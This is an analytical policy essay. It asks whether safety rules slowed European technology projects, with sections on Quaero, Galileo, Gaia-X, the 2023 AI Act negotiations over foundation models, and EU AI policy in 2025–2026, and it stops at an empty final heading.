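In AI, the closest equivalent to a cipher is the safety work around a model, such as test methods, evaluation results and filter designs. The case for publishing test methods and results is strong, since A5/2 passed an evaluation that no outsider could check. The case for publishing filter designs is weaker because a filter, unlike a cipher, does not rely on a secret key, and knowing how it works may help people get around it.

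Developers can also let outsiders inspect a model without releasing its weights, and the Code of Practice calls for them to give independent evaluators such access. The history of A5/2 suggests that these evaluators can replace public inspection only if they are free to publish the faults they find. The experts who approved A5/2 had full access to the design, but they worked to a requirement that export authorities had to accept, and they kept their findings confidential.

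## Quaero, Galileo and Gaia-X: what made them late

The operators who planned GSM promised to buy the equipment before anyone had built it. Europe later started three projects without such buyers: Quaero, a search engine; Galileo, a satellite navigation system; and Gaia-X, a scheme to link European cloud services. Governments wanted each to reduce dependence on American suppliers, and each came late or fell short. If the speed claim were right, safety requirements should be among the main reasons for these delays and shortfalls.

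### Quaero

French president Jacques Chirac and German chancellor Gerhard Schröder announced Quaero in 2005 as a European competitor to Google. The Register's *French Googleslayer gets the green light* (2008) traces the plan to a Franco-German task force on economic cooperation and quotes critics who called it "misguided and unnecessary nationalism".

Quaero's French partners planned to search images, sound and video, while the Germans were more interested in better text search and less keen on a direct rival to Google. Schröder left office within months of the announcement. At the end of 2006 Germany pulled out and funded its own programme, Theseus.

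France carried on with a consortium of 23 partners led by the electronics group Thomson. In March 2008 the European Commission approved €99 million of French aid, about half of the estimated cost of the first five years. Expatica (2008) reported that Quaero had not yet started because it lacked funding. EU law forbids governments to pay such subsidies before the Commission approves them, so regulation probably explains some of the wait, but this was competition law, unrelated to safety.

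By then the aim had also changed. Mail & Guardian's *France to give €99m to search-engine project* (2008) describes technology for sale to television companies, filmmakers and post-production firms. When the programme ended in 2013, it had produced research, prototypes and test data for tasks such as transcribing speech and recognising images, but no public search engine.

### Galileo's late start

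The United States developed its satellite navigation system, GPS, for its armed forces, and European governments wanted a civilian one that they controlled. Under the Commission's plan of November 2000, Galileo would begin commercial operation in 2008. Its first services began in December 2016, eight years late, as EU auditors noted in a later report that Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder* summarises. The fullest account of the early years is the European Court of Auditors' *The management of the Galileo programme's development and validation phase* (2009), which also shows how the cost grew:

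| Phase | Estimate in 2000 (€ million) | Estimate in 2007 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 80 | 80 |
| Development and validation | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| Deployment | 2,150 | 3,400 |
| Total | 3,330 | 5,580 |
| Of which public money | 1,800 | 5,580 |

Governments caused much of Galileo's early delay. They approved the development phase 15 months late because they disagreed about military use and private funding. The members of the European Space Agency (ESA), which was to develop the system, then argued about their national industries' shares of the work until May 2003. In the second half of 2005 some governments blocked progress again, over the make-up of the company that would run Galileo and the location of its control centres and headquarters. The late start delayed the development phase by 29 months and the deadlock by another four and a half, together more than half of the five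 years by which the phase was behind schedule in 2008.

The 2005 settlement gave Germany and Italy a Galileo control centre each. Governments had also agreed how to divide the work within the joint venture of Europe's leading space companies that was building the system. ESA complained that the venture chose subcontractors to satisfy "self-imposed industrial distribution constraints" rather than to save time or money. ESA took over the venture's job in December 2007.

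Requirements to protect the system against attack were a smaller cause. The project's security board announced new ones in 2004, when development was under way. They led to about 1,000 requests for design changes and an estimated €120 million in extra costs, roughly 12% of the overrun in the development phase. The true share may be higher, since the auditors say the changes had far-reaching consequences for work in progress. Their criticism, though, is that officials considered security too late.

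### The public-private partnership

The Commission expected private companies to pay at least two-thirds of the cost of deploying the satellites and to earn the money back from users. The temporary Galileo Joint Undertaking was to choose the companies before the end of 2004, so that they could receive the contract by the end of 2005. Two consortia competed until May 2005, when they proposed to merge. The Joint Undertaking agreed, which left it with one bidder and no estimate of what ordinary public purchasing would have cost. It postponed the contract twice, by a year each time, and never questioned in its official statements whether the deal was feasible.

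The auditors identify three risks that the companies did not want to bear. GPS signals were free, so nobody could predict what users would pay for a second system. ESA was designing the satellites, but the companies would have been responsible if the design was faulty. There was also no legal or insurance model for compensating people harmed by a Galileo failure. This third risk concerns safety, but it arose from a lack of rules, and clear liability law might have made a deal easier.

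The negotiations collapsed in early 2007, and the EU decided to pay for deployment itself. A later forecast suggests the partnership had never been realistic. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2011) put direct revenue at no more than €1.6 billion over 20 years, less than a tenth of the programme's costs in that period. De Selding's *EU formally drops Galileo satellite system's Commercial Service to favor market uptake* reports that the Commission later scrapped the paid service that was meant to bring in most of that revenue and promised a free equivalent.

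### The safety-of-life service

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position by timing signals from at least four satellites. If one satellite's clock goes wrong, the receiver can show a plausible but false position, and an aircraft descending through fog could hit the ground. Galileo's planners therefore promised a safety-of-life service for aviation and shipping, with guaranteed performance and a prompt warning whenever accuracy fell.

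The original version was to work worldwide without help from any other system. According to the impact assessment, this required more ground stations around the globe, more backup communication links, stricter specifications to deliver warnings in time, and more work to qualify the system. The European Commission's *Mid-term review of the European satellite radio navigation programmes* (2011) acknowledged that the service was adding to the programme's funding needs when completing Galileo already required another €1.9 billion.

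The strongest objection came from civil aviation bodies, the intended users. They wanted receivers to combine several satellite systems, which would be more robust, and complained that Galileo's design fitted poorly with other systems and existing standards. The Commission therefore began to redesign the service, favouring an approach in which the receiver does part of the checking. The receiver can calculate its position several times, leaving out a different satellite each time, and reject any satellite whose signal is inconsistent with the rest. The operator supplies figures on how often its satellites fail.

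Independence from GPS was the costly part of the original service. Europe gave up that independence for a design that the aviation sector considered more robust, so in this case pursuing sovereignty conflicted with what safety experts wanted.

In the meantime, European aircraft could use EGNOS, a separate European system that corrects GPS signals and warns of errors. Its safety-of-life service opened in March 2011. Galileo is now approaching aviation use. Slides from EUSPA, the EU's space agency, show that the measured probability of a Galileo satellite being faulty has been below 2 in a million since December 2016, while international aviation standards allow up to 3 in 100,000. GPS World's *ICAO adopts international standards for Galileo and future SBAS* reports that the UN's civil aviation organisation has since adopted standards for Galileo. None of this suggests that aviation authorities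 lowered their requirements for Galileo.

The plan for Galileo listed aviation among the users of its safety-of-life service. An ESA text that Copernical republished in January 2024 states that Galileo "was never designed" to meet aviation's integrity standards, which may be true of the satellites Europe launched but is not true of the plan.

### The outage of July 2019

In July 2019 Galileo's navigation and timing services failed for six days. Faulty ground equipment had disrupted the predictions of time and satellite orbits that the navigation signal depends on. DLR (2019), the German aerospace centre, reported that the failure affected both control centres, in Italy and Germany. Most users probably noticed little, because ordinary receivers also use GPS.

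An independent inquiry found that staff had mishandled equipment installed temporarily during an upgrade, and that other equipment was badly installed, according to de Selding in *Galileo July outage caused by ‘mishandling & improper installation of equipment’*. Agence Europe's *Governance of European Galileo programme on radar of an independent Inquiry Board* lists the inquiry's ten recommendations, including a review of how the Commission, ESA and the EU agency divided the work. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, conceded that "we lacked the precision to know who was doing what", as Hansens reported in *Thierry Breton intends to put governance of Galileo programme back in order*.

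*July Galileo Service Incident Inquiry Board Results* (2019), a note by the operating company Spaceopal, shows that the Commission published only a summary and withheld the detailed analysis of the causes. Outside engineers could learn far less from that summary than from the French investigators' report on Concorde.

The outage may not have breached the programme's own standards. berthub.eu's *The July Galileo Outage* calculated that the published service terms allowed a complete failure of up to 6.9 days in any 30. The EU owned the system, managed it through the Commission and set those terms. The impact assessment had argued in 2011 that the Commission could not permanently be both the "defender of the public interest" and the programme's manager. The AI Office has a similar conflict of roles.

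### What Galileo achieved

Galileo was designed to be accurate to within 4 metres horizontally and 8 metres vertically 99.5% of the time. Good receivers usually do better. A free high-accuracy service, opened in 2023, has a target accuracy of about 20 centimetres.

The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* puts the number of Galileo users at more than 4.5 billion. Most of them never chose Galileo, because phone makers build in chips that use several satellite systems at once. The number is evidence that manufacturers trust the signal, but weaker evidence of how much Europe has gained. In 2021 the EU auditors found that nobody knew the real economic benefits of the EU's space programmes, because the Commission's method of estimating them was flawed.

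Galileo did not make Europe fully independent either. In 2024, the programme launched satellites on American rockets because Europe had no suitable rocket of its own available.

### Gaia-X

Peter Altmaier, Germany's economy minister, presented Gaia-X in October 2019. American companies dominated cloud computing, and he wanted European firms and public bodies to be able to store and share data under European rules. France joined in 2020. The founders planned to set common technical rules rather than build one large European cloud company, so that customers could combine smaller providers and switch between them.

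Twenty-two French and German companies and organisations founded the Gaia-X association, which soon admitted American and Chinese firms, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Huawei and Alibaba. Only European companies could sit on the board, but the others could join the working groups that wrote the rules. The practical argument for admitting them was that most European customers already used their services, so a standard that excluded them would have had few users. The argument against was that the dominant suppliers had little interest in making it easier for customers to leave. Scaleway, a French cloud provider and founding member, announced in November 2021 that it would not renew its membership, and complained that the project had lost sight of its aims.

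Gaia-X later published specifications and labels. The highest label is meant for services beyond the reach of non-European law. Gaia-X's best-known application is Catena-X, a data-sharing network for the car industry. American companies still sell most of the cloud computing that Europeans buy.

Safety rules cannot explain this result, because Gaia-X's own rules were voluntary and writing them was its main activity. The members disagreed about whether the project should help European providers win customers or set neutral standards for everyone, and neither approach gave customers a strong reason to switch providers.

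### Sorting the causes

| Cause | Quaero | Galileo | Gaia-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | None | Higher costs, but no proven delay | None |
| Other regulation | Wait for approval of state aid | Late security requirements, unclear liability | No clear effect |
| Financing | Too little money to start | Failed partnership, then a budget gap | Minor |
| Disputes between states | Germany's departure | Late start and the deadlock of 2005 | Minor, as companies were the main opponents |
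| Changing aims | From public search engine to professional tools | New safety-of-life service, switch to public funding | Unclear from the start |
| Lack of customers | No proven demand | Free competition from GPS | Few reasons to switch |

In its mid-term review, the Commission declined to propose extra money for Galileo before 2014, which it expected to delay the full system by about four years. Technical difficulty, weak management and expensive suppliers also contributed to the delay. Rocket launches alone cost over €500 million more than planned, and the Commission noted that it had saved money on contracts that several firms competed for.

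None of the sources on these projects attributes a delay to safety requirements. The mid-term review comes closest, but it criticises the cost of the safety-of-life service. Later the same year, the impact assessment compared versions of Galileo with and without the stand-alone safety-of-life service. It forecast that all of them would be ready at the same time, because testing and integrating the system would take equally long. The Commission had often been wrong about Galileo's schedule, but the safety-of-life service was not among the first services, so Galileo could open before it was finished. The Commission also had a motive to blame outside demands for the delays, and in these sources it blamed security requirements and rocket prices but not safety requirements.

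## The 2023 dispute over foundation models in the AI Act

In 2023, European AI developers argued that the safety rules being drafted for the AI Act would keep them from catching up with American companies. The French and German governments took up their case in the last weeks of negotiation. Nobody has shown that safety requirements delayed the earlier European projects Quaero, Galileo or Gaia-X.

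Negotiators disagreed over whether to put duties on the developers of foundation models, which the final law calls general-purpose AI models, or only on those who put them to risky uses.

### From the 2021 draft to Parliament's position

The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI by use. It proposed to ban a few uses, regulate risky ones strictly and leave the rest almost alone, so a model with thousands of possible uses had no obvious place. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the national governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, agreed that some of the strict rules should also cover general-purpose systems. They left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, describes these early steps.

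The European Parliament wanted the rules in the law itself. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classing systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, objected that this would catch many harmless activities. The position Parliament adopted in June dropped the idea and instead gave developers of foundation models their own duties in a new Article 28b. They would have to show the authorities the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on. Unlike the final law, Article 28b had no threshold to spare smaller models.

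### The origin of the tiers

The Commission suggested the tiers orally on 2 and 3 October, during the trilogues (three-way talks between Parliament, Council and Commission), according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). All developers would follow good practice in areas such as documentation and testing, and some would face further duties such as outside audits. Open Future, which campaigns for open technology, noted that it had suggested something similar in July. Gulf News reported that negotiators wanted to restrain the largest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, without overburdening new start-ups. The idea was therefore meant from the start to spare small firms, which then included every potential European champion.

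Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, turned the suggestion into three tiers for the trilogue of 24 October. All foundation models would face transparency rules, "very capable" ones would face more, and a third tier would cover general-purpose systems with many registered users. On 7 November Spain proposed that the Commission alone investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models, with the power to demand access to a model (law firm Akin Gump, *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models*, 2023).

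Two days later the talks broke down. In a Council working group, several governments opposed any rules for foundation models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) calls this a sudden U-turn by Germany, France and Italy under pressure from national AI companies. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting because Spain no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at between zero and 10%. According to Agence Europe, Benifei said on 15 November that leaving the matter to later legislation might unblock the talks, but that he did not want that outcome.

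### What France, Germany and Italy proposed

Italy, France and Germany then set out their position in a "non-paper", an informal document that governments use to suggest ideas. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications and not in the technology. It rejected "un-tested norms" for foundation models, opposed the two tiers, and asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

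The mandatory part was small. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing how the model works, its capabilities and its limits. The governments listed examples of what developers already reported, including the number of parameters, bias studies and red-teaming results. A supervisory body "could" write guidelines and check the cards, and companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code.

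The governments wrote that "no sanctions would be applied initially." After an observation period of unstated length, "a sanction system could then be set up" if others had repeatedly reported breaches and the developer had not corrected them. This would first require an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment. The sanctions would have covered only breaches of transparency requirements, although the governments also wanted the codes to protect models against abuse. A developer that accurately disclosed its model's poor security in a model card would therefore not have faced sanctions.

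Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications rather than technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide" (Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023).

### The case that Mistral and Aleph Alpha made

Mistral was a few months old and had 22 employees when the final negotiations began. Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, was Germany's best-known developer of large language models and had funding from SAP and Bosch, according to Fortune (2023).

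Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told a conference in October that a model is a tool, almost a programming language, and that the people who build products with it should make them safe. In a November statement quoted by Willison (2023), he added that the C language is not regulated even though people can write malware in it. The comparison has some force, since most harm does depend on use, but it fails where the model itself does part of the harmful work. Unlike a C compiler, a model may be able to find weaknesses in a network for its user, and its developer is better placed than anyone downstream to find out whether it can.

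The second argument was about cost. In an open letter, 150 European companies complained of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget. If documentation and testing had cost a hypothetical €2 million, they would have used up about 2% of the €105 million Mistral had raised, but a negligible share of Google's budget.

Aleph Alpha's position was more nuanced than its reputation. In the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement issued on the day of the October trilogue, Aleph Alpha, two other firms and an association of AI companies accepted tiered rules in principle. They rejected a threshold based on computing power, arguing that it measured a model's size rather than its risk, would need constant updating and would be easy to evade. They also made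 an almost pure version of the speed claim, warning that extra requirements would slow companies' entry into the market.

They proposed basing the rules on whether a model was open or closed instead. Developers who published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Developers of closed models, whatever their size, would need outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. This would have exempted Mistral's open models from further duties, however capable they became, and would have been stricter on GPT-4 than the final law. It would also have exempted Meta, an American company that published its models' weights.

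### Access to ministers

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) lists the firms' contacts with policymakers. About two months after Mistral was founded, its representatives met Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission department for digital policy. President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that for the first time he had said something one week and seen the state announce it the next. Between June and November, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. The company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended the cabinet's summer retreat. In lobbying papers that LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should cover only applications, a position the German government adopted.

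Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022 and a co-founding adviser of the company. According to Social Europe, he ran Mistral's EU relations from an office the company opened in Brussels that summer. He helped start the 150 companies' letter, and he wrote that Parliament's rules amounted to a ban on European large language models. He and Mensch also sat on the French prime minister's advisory committee on generative AI.

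In 2022, as a minister, O had said "we need more regulation" and that he would accept European rules that differed from American ones. Corporate Europe Observatory presents his later opposition to rules for models as a reversal. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the draft law at the time regulated uses, and a person could support that and still oppose rules for models. The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss. The group reports that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying former colleagues in government or owning shares in technology companies, and that his Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million. French senators criticised him, but the group cites no finding that he broke the conditions.

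These contacts prove that the firms had access, but not that they changed anyone's mind. Nobody has published what they told Macron or Scholz, and American companies had made the same case earlier. Microsoft asked the Commission in March 2023 to regulate applications rather than technology. In a paper that October, Google (2023) called thresholds based on computing power unsuitable and asked for a code of practice. The champions mainly added European support for these requests.

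### Replies from researchers and smaller firms

Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre for research on foundation models, estimated the cost of 16 disclosures it proposed for all foundation models, such as computing power, capabilities and intended uses. Its researchers judged that 13 would add almost no cost to what developers already did. The other three, on data sources, a summary of the data, and risks and their mitigation, would have "some cost". The researchers asked firms that complained of burdens to say which items were onerous. A serious gap in the estimate is that it leaves out legal costs, which may well be a small firm's largest expense. It also covers the researchers' own proposal, not Parliament's Article 28b.

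Unlike Mistral, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, asked for requirements on foundation models. These firms mostly build products on other people's models. If the law had covered only applications, they would have had duties that depended on information only the model's developer had, and the Stanford researchers pointed out that developers often have the bargaining power to dictate contracts. The fixed-cost argument therefore also supports regulating foundation models, because exempting a few European model developers would have moved costs onto a much larger number of European firms.

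The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that an exemption went against the spirit of the Act. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, answered the champions most directly, saying that tiered rules would let competitors to the large AI companies emerge without onerous restrictions.

### The compromise of December 2023

On 19 November the Commission circulated a text that kept the tiers and relied on codes of practice for models with systemic risk. Spain developed this text in a note of 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), and assured governments that it contained "only very limited obligations". Spain set two thresholds for the upper tier, 10^26 operations of training compute and 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It also proposed placing the new AI Office inside the Commission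 to make the best use of resources.

*Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) shows how much the text had changed by 6 December. The compute threshold had fallen tenfold to 10^25, and the test based on business users had been removed. Developers in the upper tier had to carry out adversarial testing, which the November draft had not listed, and could not use the open-source exemption. The Commission could change the threshold through a type of legislation that gives national governments less control, which Spain had intended to resist. Developers in the lower tier, however, no longer had to evaluate their models to a set standard. Negotiators reached a political deal on the night of 8 to 9 December, after about 36 hours of talks.

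The duties stayed in the law, but negotiators moved the practical detail into a code, including the list of systemic risks and the methods for assessing and managing them. The three governments had proposed in their paper that codes replace most legal duties, whereas under the Act the code only helps a company show that it meets them. The governments also partly got the initial period without penalties that they wanted, since the duties took effect a year before the Commission could impose fines, but the law fixed the date on which that period ended.

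The negotiators probably chose computing power mainly for convenience. Spain had admitted that there was no accepted definition of a very capable model, and the Stanford researchers, who wanted a threshold based on social impact, conceded that nobody could yet measure that well. A developer knows how much computation it plans to use, so it can warn the Commission before the model exists, whereas it can count users only after release. The negotiators also answered part of the criticism by making the number a presumption rather than a fixed limit.

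Corporate Europe Observatory names only GPT-4 as caught by the threshold, while *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), an academic analysis, adds Google's Gemini. The original threshold of 10^26 would probably have caught no model on the market. Two days after the deal, Mistral published the weights of Mixtral 8x7B, which was below the threshold but matched or beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on many tests. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) took the release as proof that the Act lacked basic safety standards for all models. Mixtral also gave some support to Aleph Alpha's objection, because much of its strength came from an efficient design.

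### Did the rules favour the home firms?

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Three countries, November 2023 | Text of 6 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess the model's risks | Nobody | Every foundation model developer | Nobody, beyond what the card reports | Developers above the threshold |
| Role of outside experts | None | Included in the duties | A supervisory body could check cards | Not required |
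| Force of the rules | No rules for models | Legal duties | Compulsory model card, and a code without penalties at first | Legal duties, with a code as one way to comply |

The final text is stricter than the Commission's first draft and far stricter than the three-country paper, but weaker than Parliament's position. Mügge notes that it kept little of Parliament's broader concerns, such as environmental damage and help for people who lose out economically.

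The softening claim requires a comparison with foreign firms, and the three-country paper fits the claim badly in that comparison. OpenAI and Google were the only companies likely to face the upper tier soon, so they stood to gain most from its removal. France and Germany were in effect asking for deregulation that would have helped their champions' strongest rivals, possibly because both governments expected their own firms to cross the threshold before long.

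The December text better fits the explanation that negotiators wanted to protect European companies, because it put heavier duties on American firms than on Mistral and Aleph Alpha. But any American or Chinese developer below the threshold got the same relief, and the last changes went against the two European firms. A negotiator who mainly wanted to protect Mistral would have kept the threshold at 10^26 and the exemption for open models of every size.

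It is hard to tell how much of the November reversal was meant to protect the champions. *Taxonomy to Regulation* attributes it essentially to that aim. The timing supports this, because governments had agreed in 2022 to cover general-purpose systems and turned against rules for models after months of meetings with the two firms. There are also signs of a more general doubt about regulating models. The Commission's original draft regulated uses, the Council had postponed the details before either firm mattered, and Italy signed the November paper although neither company was Italian. No standard test for dangerous capabilities existed, and even Aleph Alpha's joint statement called the evaluation of foundation models an unsolved question.

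The national champions therefore probably explain why France and Germany fought so hard and so late. They explain less of the final text, which resembles what a cautious Council might have accepted anyway. French and German ministry papers from before the summer of 2023 could be used to test this judgement, if either government published them.

### What became of the two firms

In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership in which it would invest €15 million in Mistral, provide it with computing power and offer its models to Microsoft's customers. The companies' talks had overlapped with Mistral's campaign for looser rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, and the Commission said it would look into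 the partnership under competition law. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Jacobin (2024) that such deals let the largest technology companies co-opt or neutralise possible challengers.

Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and €15 million was small beside what it had already raised, so the overlap does not prove that it was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. But its supporters had argued that looser rules would give Europe independent models, and within three months Mistral depended partly on the American company for computing power and customers. The AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment* argues more broadly that attention to Mistral and Aleph Alpha hides how far Europe's AI market depends on global suppliers.

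Both firms accepted the result. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis said it was fine after significant improvements at the end. In March 2025 Mensch told Bertuzzi (2025) that regulation was not Europe's biggest problem, and pointed instead to fragmented markets and European companies' limited ambition in adopting AI. This weakens the speed claim considerably, since Mensch himself had pressed it, though by then he was judging a milder law than the one he had fought.

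Aleph Alpha still fell behind, and it gave up developing frontier models to sell software that helps organisations use AI. The Act's duties for models did not yet apply, so a lack of money and customers is the likelier cause. CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the company's 2023 revenue at less than €1 million. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that Mistral was the only European start-up left that could plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google.

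In April 2026 the Canadian company Cohere announced that it would combine with Aleph Alpha, which had by then parted with Andrulis (The Decoder, *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*). Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl supermarkets, committed €500 million in financing (Schwarz Digits, *Sovereign AI for the World*, 2026). Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed the merger agreement on 16 September, subject to regulatory approval (Potter, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, 2026). The combined firm will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Cohere's shareholders will own about 90% of it, according to a Handelsblatt report summarised in hightechinvesting's *Aleph Alpha & Cohere*.

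## European AI policy in 2025 and 2026: investment, postponed rules and first enforcement

On 11 February 2025, at the Paris summit where JD Vance told Europe to ease its technology rules, Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a programme meant to mobilise €200 billion for AI. The same day, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models still took effect as planned six months later, and the AI Office began to enforce them in August 2026, although the events of that February day had given some reason to suspect that Europe was trading safety for sovereignty.

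### Gigafactories and the budget dispute

Of the €200 billion, private investors had pledged €150 billion through the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and funds organised by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, and the Commission promised the other €50 billion. These pledges are not binding, so the total indicates ambition more than actual spending.

The Commission earmarked €20 billion for AI gigafactories and hoped for up to five. Under its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, each would hold about 100,000 advanced chips, roughly four times as many as each of the AI Factories then being set up, so that European developers could train the largest models in Europe.

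By November 2026 von der Leyen was citing seven gigafactories and about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That is still a little over €4 billion each. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the plan was not yet fully under way because member states were fighting over competitiveness spending in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. As with Galileo's satellites, private investors are supposed to provide most of the money, but governments have to settle their own share first. The reported causes of the delay are financial, so this case doesn't support the speed claim.

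The plan did not make access to these computers depend on passing a safety test. The Commission left model safety to the AI Act, and its main proposal for the Act was a service desk to help companies comply.

That may be enough for models that reach the market. If each chip performed a sustained 3 × 10^14 operations a second, 100,000 of them would pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 in about four days. A developer that used a whole gigafactory for a training run at least that long would therefore have to meet all the Act's frontier duties when it released the model. A condition on funding would matter most before release, when it is less certain that the law applies. Public funders could require developers who use subsidised chips to let the AI Office test a model before anyone outside the company can use it. Subsidised computing time is one of the few substitutes governments have for the export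 pressure that kept Airbus to strict standards.

The Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package of 2026 includes a Cloud and AI Development Act. The act's two main aims, announced in the 2025 plan, were to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits, and to ensure that highly critical services could run on secure European clouds. Security here concerns who can read the data or switch off the service, and has little to do with whether a model running on those clouds could help someone make a weapon.

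### The liability directive

The Commission had proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI win compensation. Someone who sues normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is hard when the evidence is inside the defendant's system. Under the directive, courts could have ordered providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and in some cases could have presumed that a provider's breach of duty had caused the harm.

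The Commission said it was withdrawing the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement on the text. Axel Voss, who was steering the directive through Parliament, opposed the withdrawal, although in 2023 he had resisted Parliament's broadest proposals for the AI Act.

The abandoned directive would not have required developers to test their models, so its loss did not directly weaken the frontier rules, but it did remove an incentive to test them. The EU revised its product liability law in 2024 to cover software, and the new version applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it. If an AI agent broke into a company's network, the company would have to rely on ordinary national law, whereas the directive would have helped businesses too.

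### The request to stop the clock

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them ASML, Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas and Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The EU AI Champions Initiative, the group behind most of InvestAI's headline sum, organised the letter. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include the American companies Google, Apple and Meta, had asked for a pause a week earlier.

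The signatories wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment or medical devices, and general-purpose models, for which rules were due to take effect within a month. The next day, a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. This is fairly direct evidence against the softening claim, since Mistral asked for relief on frontier rules and did not get it.

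In September 2025 Mario Draghi called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. Two months later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Parliament and the Council adopted the part on AI in 2026, postponing the high-risk rules before the first of their original deadlines.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
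|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for models already on the market in August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

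The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for one group of systems and 12 months for the other. It did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55 or the 10^25 threshold. The closest it came to relief for frontier developers was a few extra months to label AI-generated content from systems already on sale. It also extended the AI Office's supervision to most AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model.

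Officially, the rules were delayed because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The argument is sound but incomplete. The unclear rules on pressure equipment at Flamanville show the risk of starting before everyone knows what the rules require, and preparation was still unfinished a year after the proposal. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a Commission consultation, open until January 2027, on a form for assessing the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights. But company employees fill many of the seats on the committees that write the standards, so industry had some influence over the lateness it then complained about, much as carmakers did in the working group on road tests.

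### Signing and refusing the Code

The Code of Practice appeared a week after the open letter, and Mistral agreed to sign it the same month. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had 26 names. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the Italian firm Domyn from Europe. The list contained no Chinese developer. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

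Europe's champion thus accepted a rulebook that one of the largest American developers rejected. Signing required very little work from most of the 26 signatories, though, because the safety chapter applies only to companies with models above the systemic-risk threshold, and many of the signatories were small firms unlikely to train one. Companies such as OpenAI, whose models were plainly covered, committed to far more work by signing.

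Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists during the year before it could impose fines. The Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, about two months before it gained its full powers, so this safeguard was missing for most of that year.

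### The first requests for information

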